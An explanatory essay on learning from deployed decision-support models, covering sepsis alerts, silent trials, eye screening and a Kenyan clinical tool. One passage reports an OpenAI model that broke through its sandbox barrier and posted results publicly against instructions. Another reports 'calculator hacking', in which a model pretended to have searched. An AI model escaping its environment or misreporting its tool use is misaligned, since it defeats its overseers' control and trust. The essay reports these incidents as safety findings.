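# Deploying an imperfect model to learn from it: user trust, failure monitoring and training data in high-stakes decision support

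## What does it mean to deploy an imperfect model in order to learn from it?

Decision support software advises a person who makes the final decision. Hospitals use it to warn of deteriorating patients, lenders to score loan applications, and judges and caseworkers to estimate risk. All such tools make mistakes, some of which are discovered only after people have begun to act on the advice. Developers who know their model is imperfect can release it and learn from what happens, or hold it back and keep improving it on the data they already have. Early release can expose failures and supply new training data. It can also harm the people whose cases the model gets wrong, and drive away the users whose reactions the developers hoped to learn from.

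One widely used example is an alert for sepsis, a condition in which infection leads to organ failure and early treatment can save lives. Epic Systems, a maker of electronic health records, supplies hospitals with a model that scores every patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. By August 2025, according to the company, 731 hospitals were using the second version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated that version on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. For the analysis, the researchers set the threshold so that the alert caught 60% of sepsis cases at each system. Only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. At the University of Michigan, where the figure was 13%, this works out at roughly 800 visits rightly flagged, 5,300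 wrongly flagged and 540 cases missed in four months.

The nurse or doctor who receives the alert is the user, and the patient is the decision subject. The user can dismiss a bad alert, but the patient bears the consequences of a missed infection or needless antibiotics, often without knowing that a score exists. Live use begins when the model's output reaches users and can change what they do. A silent trial, in which the model runs on real cases with its output hidden, is therefore not live use. Developers can also choose a staged release, in which they widen access in steps, perhaps from one ward to one hospital to many, and check the results before each step.

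### Imperfect compared with what?

It is hard to judge whether an alert that misses four cases in ten is fit for use without knowing how many of those cases doctors would have caught unaided, how soon, and whether catching them earlier would have helped.

Even the model's measured accuracy depends on whether researchers evaluate it by patient or by individual score. A common measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above a randomly chosen patient without it, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, applied it to the same Epic model in 31,951 hospital stays. The AUC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score before sepsis began, but 0.62 when they evaluated every score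 separately, which is closer to what a nurse sees during a shift.

What the model is compared with matters at least as much. Epic's second version is clearly better than its first. At the same 60% catch rate, Wong and colleagues found that only 7% to 14% of the older version's flags were correct. They also compared the new version with clinicians, counting the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a body-fluid culture as the moment of recognition. Among correctly flagged patients, the alert came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order, depending on the health system. This is encouraging, but it is not a comparison with unaided decisions, because the clinicians could see the alerts, which may have prompted some of those orders. An earlier alert also does not mean that patients did better.

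Measuring whether an alert helps patients requires a comparison group whose clinicians saw no alert. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi, Vishwakarma and colleagues, 2025) describes such a trial, SCREEN, with 60,055 patients at five Saudi hospitals. The alert was a simple rule based on breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state, not a learned model like Epic's. It ran silently on every ward at first, and the researchers then made it visible ward by ward in random order. Within 90 days, 3.2% of patients had died in hospital with visible alerts and 3.1% without. But after adjustment for the date and for differences between wards, the risk of death was 15% lower with visible alerts (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%).

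In Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis Screening Decreases Mortality. Well, not really*, a physician stresses the crude figures and argues that alerts push doctors into unnecessary treatment. The crude comparison is unfair because most patients with visible alerts came later, during the COVID-19 pandemic, and more of them had weakened immune systems. Adjustment was necessary, but it means the benefit depends on a statistical model. The trial also gives some support to the worry about overtreatment, since dialysis and similar kidney treatment, *C. difficile* infections (which often follow antibiotics) and emergency resuscitation calls all rose.

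Other evidence is inconclusive. *The Effect of Early Warning Systems for Sepsis on Mortality* (Ein Alshaeba, Marhoffer and Holleck, 2025) pooled seven randomised studies published before SCREEN. The odds of death were 16% lower with alerts, but the confidence interval ran from a 40% reduction to an 18% increase. *Digital alerting to improve sepsis detection and patient outcomes in NHS Trusts* (Honeyford, Cooke and colleagues, 2026) studied four English hospital groups. Deaths among patients with serious infections fell in all four after sepsis screening tools were introduced. After adjusting for existing trends and changes in who was admitted, the researchers could link a significant fall to the digital alert in only one group.

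Part of the difficulty is that releasing a model tends to remove the comparison needed to evaluate it. Honeyford and colleagues note that English hospitals have generally introduced alerts without randomising or phasing them in, either of which would have left a comparison group. Wong and colleagues would have liked to run both Epic versions silently side by side, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts for patient care. A developer who wants to know whether a model beats unaided judgement has to arrange the comparison before users rely on the model.

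### Failures and training examples

"Learning from deployment" can mean that developers find out how a released model fails, or that they collect examples to train the next one.

A single case may reveal a failure that nobody had thought to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an example, although it involves an autonomous model and not decision support. OpenAI had given some staff access to a model built to work alone for long periods. In one task, the model was instructed to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the barrier around its working environment, then published the results on a public website. OpenAI's existing tests had not captured this kind of behaviour, so the company paused access and built new tests from the incidents. Estimating how often a known failure occurs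 takes far more data. Wong and colleagues' narrow error margins, for example, are based on 7,401 sepsis cases.

Training a model requires a lot of data from the start. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) trained a local copy of Epic's sepsis model on about 250,000 patient visits at Mass General Brigham, a hospital system in Massachusetts (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*). If sepsis was as common in those visits as in the team's later test period (2.9%), only about 7,000 of them involved sepsis. All of this data came from past records of ordinary care. The need for training examples therefore does not by itself justify release; developers also have to show that live use would supply something the records lack.

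Learning about failures and collecting training data also require different safeguards. To learn about failures, a developer needs a record of what the model advised and what the user did, someone who reads it, and a way to switch the model off. A small group of users may be enough. Training data must also represent the people on whom the next model will be used, and the outcomes in it must be correct. Using the model can make those recorded outcomes wrong. In the study by Wong and colleagues, a patient counted as having sepsis only if signs of organ failure coincided with a culture order and antibiotics. If an alert leads a doctor to order both for a patient whose organs are failing for some other reason, the record will show sepsis, the alert will count as correct, and a model trained on that record will learn to repeat the mistake. This is a feedback loop, in which a model's output changes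 the data later used to judge or retrain it. The researchers acknowledge that it may have inflated their accuracy figures, but they have reason to think the effect was small, because the new alert replaced an older one and recorded sepsis rates did not change.

These differences create a trade-off in how widely to release the model. A narrow, closely watched release is good for finding failures but yields few training examples. A wide release yields many examples but exposes many decision subjects to the model before anyone knows how it fails.

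### Why learning depends on trust

Either kind of learning depends on what users do with the advice. Trust, in this context, is a user's willingness to act on the model's output. Behaviour is usually a better guide to it than opinion. On the SCREEN wards with visible alerts, Arabi and colleagues found that doctors acknowledged the alert for 72% of flagged patients. Yet only 14% of flagged patients had intravenous fluids ordered within 12 hours, against 7% where the alert stayed hidden. The alert changed behaviour, but clicking on it was a long way from acting on it. (Some of that restraint was no doubt sound judgement about false alarms.)

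When users trust a model too little, developers lose information they could have learned from. Wong and colleagues estimate that staff using the Epic alert would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that develops within the next 12 hours. A nurse who has seen twenty false alarms may dismiss the next one without reading it. In the record, that dismissal looks the same as a considered disagreement, so a developer who treats it as a correction will be misled. Users who abandon the tool leave no record.

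The harm from too much trust is harder to see. Users over-rely on a model when they follow its output even though it is wrong and they could have known better. They stop overruling the model, so its errors enter the record as agreed decisions. A developer who counts objections will see the number fall and may conclude that the model has improved. Learning from live use works best when users take the advice seriously but still check it, which is hard for busy people to do.

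### Release as a way of learning at AI laboratories

AI laboratories have argued publicly about early release since 2019. That year, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs. The company withheld the trained model for fear of malicious use and published a much smaller version instead. In May, as MIT Technology Review reported, it changed course and adopted a staged release. The first version was 8% of the full model's size, and the next was about a quarter. Each stage released a larger model rather than widening the group of users. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019) explains that the intervals gave time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. OpenAI released the full model that November. Others had already published larger models by then, so the last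 stage could have done little to protect the public. The company said it had continued the staged release to give the field a complete test case.

OpenAI later adopted iterative deployment, which means releasing successive models partly to learn from their use. It explained its reasons in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025). The company had once expected a sudden leap to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most mental tasks), and says this is why it treated GPT-2 more cautiously than the model's power warranted. It now expects gradual progress. It argues that if each system resembles the one before, using the current system is the way to learn how to make the next one safe, and that release also gives society time to adapt.

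Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, disputes this history. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports him saying that OpenAI released GPT-2 incrementally, sharing lessons at each step, and that none of the caution was based on a belief in sudden leaps. The record from 2019 mostly supports his account, although the staged plan came three months after the initial refusal. He was more concerned that if GPT-2 is remembered as a case of needless alarm, anyone who wants to delay a future model will need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

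The safety argument also depends on successive models being similar. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and the changes between them small, and he doubted that OpenAI's models fit that description. OpenAI concedes that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. Epic's alert fits the description no better, since four years separated its two versions and the second is a different type of model.

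Companies also have a commercial interest in releasing models early. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, points out that ChatGPT's release brought OpenAI a huge increase in capital and attention and helped turn it into a product company. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's research on long-term risks, said when he left in 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, lists a commercial perspective on AI development beside a national and a human one, and argues that competition drives progress and gives people choice. Honeyford and colleagues found that money also influenced English hospitals, which adopted sepsis alerts partly to comply with national financial incentive programmes.

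The safety argument may still be sincere, but a developer has reasons to release whether or not there is much to learn. Mowshowitz supports iterative deployment for current models on the condition that developers use it partly to find out when to stop. For a sepsis alert, that would mean deciding before release how many missed cases or needless treatments would be enough reason to switch it off.

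## How much can be learned before anyone relies on the model?

Developers can learn a good deal about a model's failures without showing anyone its advice. They usually start with a retrospective test, in which they train the model on part of their historical data and check its predictions against the known outcomes in the rest. But the test cases come from the same clinics, years and machines as the training cases, so a model can pass by relying on peculiarities of that data.

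A silent trial is harder to pass this way, because the model runs on new cases as they arrive, with its output hidden. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) also call it a "silent evaluation" or "shadow trial". In *Artificial intelligence in context*, they see a major gap in local evidence of how well and how safely AI tools perform. A silent trial is one way for a hospital to fill that gap.

### The model that flagged every kidney

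The Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto ran such a trial on a model for infants with hydronephrosis, kidney swelling caused by poor drainage. Some of these kidneys recover on their own and others need surgery. To tell them apart, doctors repeat ultrasound scans every few months for several years, and sometimes order a test that involves a radioactive tracer and a catheter. In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) hoped to spare children some of these procedures by predicting from early ultrasound images which kidneys were obstructed, meaning that the child eventually had surgery. They had 1,643 kidney scans from 294 children and held back a random fifth for testing, on which the model's AUC was 0.90.

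The silent trial ran from August to December 2020. Clinicians assessed and treated children as usual while a separate research team fed the images from each visit into the model and recorded its predictions. The team later looked up which children had gone on to surgery. Over 523 scans of 150 children, the AUC was 0.50, no better than chance. At the threshold the team had set, the model flagged every scan as showing an obstruction, including the 387 that did not.

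The team suspected three causes. The new patients were younger (35 weeks on average, against 61), the proportion of left to right kidneys had changed, and the images looked different even after the same processing. Giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUC only to 0.51. Blanking out one or the other raised it slightly more, to 0.57 and 0.54. Then the researchers noticed that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. When they saved the new images as JPEGs before the model read them, the AUC rose to 0.85.

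That 0.85 is a little high, since the team measured it on the same scans it had used to find the fault. After retraining on both sets of data, the model reached an AUC of 0.91 on 711 new scans in a second silent trial, which was a fairer test. The model was still imperfect, but the hospital now knew that it caught 97% of the obstructed kidneys and also flagged nearly half of the others.

Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues (2025) comment in *AI as an intervention* that the team could have saved time by comparing the two populations before the trial. This is fair, and running a few dozen recent files through the model might have exposed the format problem in an afternoon. But it would have been harder to know beforehand which difference mattered. The team's first two explanations were sensible, yet both turned out to be nearly irrelevant.

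Running the model silently also keeps its predictions from affecting the data. The surgeons never saw the predictions, so the model could not influence who had surgery or create the kind of feedback loop that may have made the sepsis alert look better than it was. The recorded outcome still depends on human decisions, because surgeons differ in when they operate and parents differ in what they want.

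### Waiting for outcomes

Some outcomes take longer to appear than a silent trial can reasonably last. In June and July 2024, seven hospital trusts in Greater Manchester silently ran a commercial tool on 13,802 chest X-rays ordered by GPs. The tool recognises 124 kinds of abnormality, and hospitals must choose which ones move an X-ray up the queue for a radiologist. Two months was too short to find out which patients had lung cancer. Bramley, Sharman and colleagues therefore assumed that 1% of the X-rays showed a detectable cancer, and measured the tool's catch rate on 1,282 earlier patients with confirmed cancers (*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, 2026).

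The combination let them compare settings before any patient was affected. With 18 abnormalities selected, the tool caught 91% of the known cancers and would have prioritised 11% of the GPs' X-rays. With 41, it caught 97% but would have prioritised 38%, too many for prioritising to help much. Clinicians settled on 32, which caught 96% and would have prioritised 22%. But the researchers had included only cancers for which the original radiologist's report described something abnormal. The study therefore cannot show whether the tool would find cancers that radiologists miss, which is one of the main things a hospital would want to know.

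Silent trials vary widely in quality. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes a scoping review (a survey that maps existing research on a topic) by Lana Tikhomirov's team, which found large differences in how researchers run these trials and what they measure. Some researchers focused on measures with no clinical use, while others did the bare minimum and gave no details of how the model performed in a clinical setting. No formal guidelines exist. Melissa McCradden, a co-author of the review who also worked on the kidney trial, would like silent trials to become mandatory. The kidney trial supports her case, but without an agreed standard, a hospital could meet the requirement with the kind of trial the review criticises.

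There is little published evidence on what happens to models after development. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, searched four databases up to February 2026 and found eighteen studies that met their criteria, only some of which were silent evaluations.

### Replaying real conversations

A silent trial has to wait for new cases, but developers who already have a model in use can instead run its successor on past cases. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, explain how OpenAI does this for ChatGPT. After removing identifying details, they pick users' messages at random from real conversations with the current model. The unreleased model sees each conversation up to that message and writes the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and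 another AI model then grades them for known kinds, such as inventing facts or lying about the use of a tool. The share of bad replies is the forecast of the rate after release. Once the model is released, the researchers check the forecast by grading real conversations in the same way.

Most prompts in conventional safety tests were written or selected for their difficulty, so the tests can show that a failure is possible but reveal little about how often it will happen. Models can also recognise them as tests and may behave differently. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether transcripts came from tests or from ordinary use, it labelled at least 98.9% of the conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was close to the rate for real ones.

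The study draws on about 1.3 million conversations from four ChatGPT releases between August 2025 and March 2026. Replaying correctly predicted whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common in 12 of 13 comparisons (92%), against 7 (54%) for an older test made of prompts on which earlier models had failed. This large difference comes from only a few comparisons, all of them cases in which the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Across all 27 comparisons, replaying was right in 20 and the older test in 16. Developers do not know beforehand which rates will change that much, so the smaller advantage is the better guide to what they can expect.

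Predicting the rates themselves was harder. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as with the previous model. The worst error involved "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do sums while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Assuming no change would have given 11, which is much closer.

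The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the real product, a fault similar to the kidney model's file format problem and probably just as fixable. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the product, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. They also found that their audit would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. They found this in hindsight, however, and finalized even the GPT-5.4 forecasts after that model's release, though before looking at its real failure rates.

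A first release has no earlier conversations to replay, but public data can partly substitute for them. The researchers repeated the exercise with WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users agreed to make public in return for free access to ChatGPT. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 with recent private data, and correctly predicted which of two models was better 64% of the time. A hospital developer could similarly use public patient records, but would face the same drawback, since other hospitals' patients and record-keeping differ from its own. Both substitutes depend on an earlier release by someone else.

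### When can testing stop?

If a model has run silently for months without a serious failure, how reassuring that is depends on the number of cases. If failures occur in a fraction p of cases, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n cases without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n (the "rule of three").

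A hospital that tests a model on 1,500 patients without a single dangerous recommendation can rule out a rate above roughly 1 in 500. If it then uses the model for 50,000 patients a year, there could still be up to about 100 dangerous recommendations annually. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to public safety tests for chatbots. A model that produces harmful output once in every 1,000 prompts has a 73% chance of producing none in a test of 313 prompts. Cutting that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 prompts, but the largest test set the paper examines has 2,100.

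It is especially hard to measure how well a model works for small groups of patients. Kwong and colleagues report that their repaired model caught 100% of the obstructed kidneys in girls, with a confidence interval of 100% to 100%, but the second silent trial included only six such scans. The 3/n approximation is too rough for so few cases, but the exact calculation shows that a model that misses 39% of obstructed kidneys would still catch all six about 5% of the time.

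The rule of three applies to failures that testers know to look for. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) try to bound the chance that the next case will reveal a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. Ecologists face the same problem when they want to know how likely the next animal is to belong to a species they haven't recorded. The classic estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, is the share of recorded animals that are the only ones of their species seen so far. If 20 of 400 animals fit that description, the chance that the next will belong to an unrecorded species is about 5%.

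The usual error margins for this estimate assume that the number of cases was chosen in advance. But developers usually test for a while, look at the result, and keep testing until the number looks good enough. Each look is another chance for a lucky run to push the bound below the true value, and a lucky run also makes the developer more likely to stop. A bound that is wrong 5% of the time at a single look can be wrong much more often if someone checks it every day. Li and colleagues therefore construct a bound that has at least a 95% chance of holding throughout testing, however often the developer looks.

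The method works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with one dollar and bets that the chance of a new kind of failure is below 10%. In a simplified version, her money grows by 10% after every case without a new kind of failure, and she loses 90% of it after every case with one. If the true chance is 10% or more, these bets are at best fair, so the probability that she ever turns her dollar into 20 is at most 1 in 20. If she does reach 20 dollars, the developer can stop and conclude that the chance has fallen below 10%. This takes 32 cases if no new kind of failure appears, and each one that does appear adds about 24 cases. The full method averages over bets of different sizes and starting times, so that she can still recover from many early discoveries. It relies on the chance of a new kind of failure only falling as the list of known failures grows. This holds for a fixed model, but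 changing the model partway may introduce failures that could not have appeared in the earlier cases.

The researchers tried the method on about 5,000 recorded sessions in which AI agents wrote software for real users. An AI judge had identified the failures, which the team grouped into 538 kinds. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to establish that the chance of a new kind of failure in the next session was below 10%. Using a cheaper, less accurate judge for most sessions reduced the number that needed careful labelling to 896, but raised the total to 8,943. The number of sessions needed also depends on how finely testers divide failures into kinds. With a coarser list, new kinds run out sooner and testers need fewer sessions to reach the same threshold, although the model is no safer.

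The most important assumption is that the test cases resemble later use, or differ from it in a way the developer can measure and correct for. Ten thousand more of the original JPEG files would have produced a reassuring bound for the kidney model without showing how it would handle PNGs. The bound also doesn't account for harm, because a fatal error and a trivial one each count as one kind of failure. No feasible amount of sampling can rule out a sufficiently rare disaster. Williams and colleagues accept the same limit for their replays, since a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear among one million.

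### Output that nobody acts on

The kidney predictions went into a research file, and OpenAI's replayed conversations end with the new model's reply, so no user could believe, question or act on either. This makes the methods safe, but they cannot measure how a model's output affects users' decisions. Joshi and colleagues argue that a clinical model is best understood as an intervention, like a drug, because it can help patients only by changing what clinicians do. A silent trial can show that a prediction was right, but not that a doctor would have believed it or that acting on it would have helped the patient.

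Developers can narrow this gap a little without releasing anything. Joshi and colleagues recommend using past records to estimate what would have happened if clinicians had followed the model, for instance by studying patients whose clinicians happened to make the decision it would have suggested. But clinicians had reasons for treating those patients differently, and those reasons may not be in the records. Developers can also ask people what they think. Kwong and colleagues surveyed 44 families, and 68% supported using AI in their child's care. Some of the others feared that it would replace their conversations with the doctor. Such answers help developers design and explain a tool, but they are a poor guide to what a parent or surgeon will do when the model predicts, perhaps wrongly, that a particular baby needs an operation.

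Even practical benefits are hard to establish through silent running. *High Time for Pathology AI* notes that it can suggest where a tool might save pathologists time, but cannot directly show that it does. The time saved also depends on how much pathologists trust the tool. They may lose time by checking every slide twice if they distrust it, or save time by no longer looking carefully if they trust it too much.

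## Which failures appear only in live use?

Once people can act on a model's output, the model can fail in ways that have little to do with the accuracy of its predictions. The patients, images or records may be unlike those it was developed on. Its advice may fit poorly into the workflow, coming too late or taking too much effort to obtain. Users may ignore good advice or follow bad advice. Even if their decisions improve, the people those decisions affect may be no better off.

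A silent trial can catch most input failures, as it did with the kidney model's file formats, and some workflow failures, but none that depend on users acting on the advice.

### Eye screening in Thailand

In an early study of a model in live use, Google tested a tool in Thailand for detecting diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. The country had about 4.5 million patients and 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist, who could take ten weeks to reply. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, the model was over 90% accurate and could in principle give a result in under ten minutes.

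Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics that used the system. The developers had designed the model to reject poor images to avoid unreliable results. But the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, and the model rejected more than a fifth of the images. Patients with a rejected image had to see a specialist on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. Some nurses wasted time retaking or editing photographs. Each image also took 60 to 90 seconds to upload, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*, and one nurse complained of screening only ten patients in two hours. Some nurses, worried about the hardship of a referral, discouraged patients from taking part (NZ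 Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI*).

A silent trial would have revealed the rejected images within days. It would also have exposed the slow uploads if the researchers had sent the images over the clinics' own connections during working hours rather than in a batch overnight. But it would not have shown nurses steering patients away, because there would have been no referrals to avoid. This affects learning as well as care, because if nurses hold back the patients for whom a referral would be hardest, researchers see fewer of the people whom the tool harms most.

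Google changed the study's rules so that specialists reviewed rejected images alongside the patient's records before deciding on a referral, as Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*. It also began holding workshops in which clinicians designed new ways of working with the tool. The model's accuracy on usable images had not been the main problem. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022) later reported in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* that, among 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites, the model caught 91% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 85% for the specialists who checked the images, and raised about as many false alarms.

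Rejected images have remained common. By 2025, the tool had screened more than 600,000 people in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) found that the tool rejected 20.9% of a random sample of 4,537 images as ungradable, while human graders rejected 13.1%. For patients over 60, the tool rejected about a third. The researchers, several of whom work for Google, explain that the developers set the quality threshold high to protect the accuracy of the diagnosis, and that each hospital could in principle adjust it. The rejections in Thailand were therefore partly the result of a trade-off, in which some patients make needless journeys so that the remaining diagnoses are more reliable.

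### A failure that hospitals could have found silently

Hundreds of US hospitals had adopted the first version of Epic's sepsis alert before outside researchers published a large test of its accuracy. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) examined 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Epic had developed the model on data from three health systems and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the AUC in Michigan was 0.63.

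At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. The study also estimated what the alert could add to doctors' existing care. Of 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged only 183 (7%) who had not received timely antibiotics.

The researchers found this using only the model's scores and the hospital's records. Any hospital could have made the same comparison before showing staff any scores or alerts. Years of live use had not exposed the problem, because a nurse who dismisses a false alarm cannot tell how many others there have been, and nobody receives an alert for a missed case. Epic has since replaced this version with the more accurate one that Wong, Currey and colleagues tested in 2026.

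### When good advice comes at the wrong moment

Penda Health, a network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, found that its tool, AI Consult, gave good advice that many clinicians did not use. Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a one-year internship. AI Consult uses a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, to check the officer's notes for possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda developed the tool and what happened when half of its officers received it. OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

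In the first version, released in February 2024, officers had to press a button and choose which part of the visit they wanted feedback on. Penda's quality team reviewed 100 random cases, gave 85 of the replies one of the top two marks out of five, and found no unsafe replies. Officers used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct, practical advice, even though the review alone made the tool look ready.

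Penda therefore rebuilt the tool to run automatically. Whenever an officer finishes a section of the record, such as symptoms, tests, diagnosis or medicines, it sends the notes to the LLM. A green tick means that the model found no problems. A yellow bell offers advice that the officer can open or ignore. A red pop-up warns of a serious problem, and the officer must acknowledge it before continuing but can still reject the advice.

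Penda needed several attempts to get the timing right. It first tried checking the notes when the officer sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, the officer had often explained the next steps to the patient and found it awkward to change them. In another design, acknowledging a red alert triggered a new check of notes that the officer was still writing, which could lead to one pop-up after another. Before Penda added the green tick, officers would wait in case an alert was coming.

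Penda discovered most of these problems by having staff try the tool before its release. A silent trial would have missed them because staff would not have seen the pop-ups that could annoy them. But Penda did not need to expose patients to the model's advice to find these problems. Developers can catch many workflow failures by watching users work through realistic cases.

One serious fault appeared only after release. When Penda's staff sat in with officers at every clinic, they saw that the advice was arriving too late to be useful. The system had slowed because so many consultations were sending requests at once. Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. A silent trial could have caught the delay, but only if it had run in enough consulting rooms simultaneously and someone had timed the responses.

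### Getting users to act on the advice

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the officers in each of 15 clinics and ran the tool silently for the other half. Korom and colleagues could therefore compare officers who saw the alerts with officers for whom the tool generated the same kinds of alerts but didn't show them.

The main measure of uptake was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which at least one of the tool's final checks was still red. In the first weeks it was 35% to 40% both for officers who saw the warnings and for those who did not, so the warnings were having little effect.

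Penda then tried to change this. Clinical leaders discussed real cases in which an officer had acted on a red alert and improved the patient's care. A respected colleague at each clinic coached the others. Managers told officers their left-in-red rates and how they ranked against their peers, and praised those who used the tool well. They also asked officers to write their notes during the visit, because some had been writing them after the patient had collected the medicines. The left-in-red rate fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without it.

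To find out whether care had improved, 108 physicians reviewed the records of 5,666 of the study's nearly 40,000 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. From March onwards, after the first month, officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). Diagnostic errors occurred in roughly 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in roughly 49% and 57%. In the first month, treatment errors had been only 4% lower with the tool, which could easily have been due to chance. Coaching probably helped, but Penda had also made the tool faster and adjusted its alerts, and the study cannot separate these effects.

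The left-in-red rate is useful for checking whether anyone reads the alerts, but it is a risky target. The reviewing physicians found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits where the diagnosis was left in red, compared with 21% of those left in green. The warnings were informative, but the reviewers saw no diagnostic error in more than half of the visits left in red. Officers who tried to reduce their rate to zero would sometimes have to change a sound decision. Rewarding them for agreeing with the tool could encourage the over-reliance that developers should try to prevent.

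Officers with the tool also began to write longer notes, with a median of about 600 characters against 490 in the other group. The share of visits in which the first check came back red fell from 45% to 35%. Korom and colleagues see this as a sign that officers were learning to avoid common mistakes, but the officers may also have been learning to write notes that the tool would not flag. Either way, the model's inputs in live use differed from those it would have received in a silent trial.

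Users can affect inputs much more when the public writes to a chatbot directly. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that chatbots identified medical problems with 95% accuracy in the lab, but did worse than a Google search when volunteers asked for help, because of how the volunteers phrased their requests.

Two deaths at Penda show that a correct output may not be enough to protect a patient. One patient was a young adult with chest pain. The tool raised several red alerts about the heart and lungs, but the officer was in the comparison group and was not shown them. The other was an infant with fever, vomiting and low oxygen. This officer did have the tool, which recommended giving oxygen, but red alerts did not appear reliably in the first month, and the researchers could not tell whether the officer saw them. A silent trial would have counted both cases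 as successes for the model.

### Better decisions without better outcomes

Patients in the 2025 study did not clearly benefit. In a follow-up call eight days after their visit, 3.8% of those whose officer had AI Consult said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and fewer than 40% of patients answered the call.

A randomised trial at 16 Penda clinics followed almost immediately, from April to July 2025. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published the results in 2026 in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. Research assistants telephoned the patients after 3 and 14 days. The main outcome was treatment failure, meaning that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed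 unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or a harmful prescription. A panel of Kenyan family physicians decided which cases qualified, without knowing whether the officer had used the tool.

Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. The crude failure rate was higher with the tool while the adjusted odds were lower because the researchers randomised officers, not patients, so the groups contained very different numbers from each clinic. At one clinic, 585 patients saw an officer without the tool and 90 saw an officer with it, while at another, 24 saw an officer without it and 329 saw an officer with it. The adjusted figure is the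 fairer comparison, but it is still compatible with no benefit.

The records looked better, however. Experts reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a more favourable rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes were about 70% higher with the tool. But Agweyu and colleagues found no clear improvement in antibiotic or malaria prescribing, or in the diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure and child malnutrition. Some of these comparisons involved few patients, but they are still a reason to doubt that higher ratings of the notes translate directly into better care.

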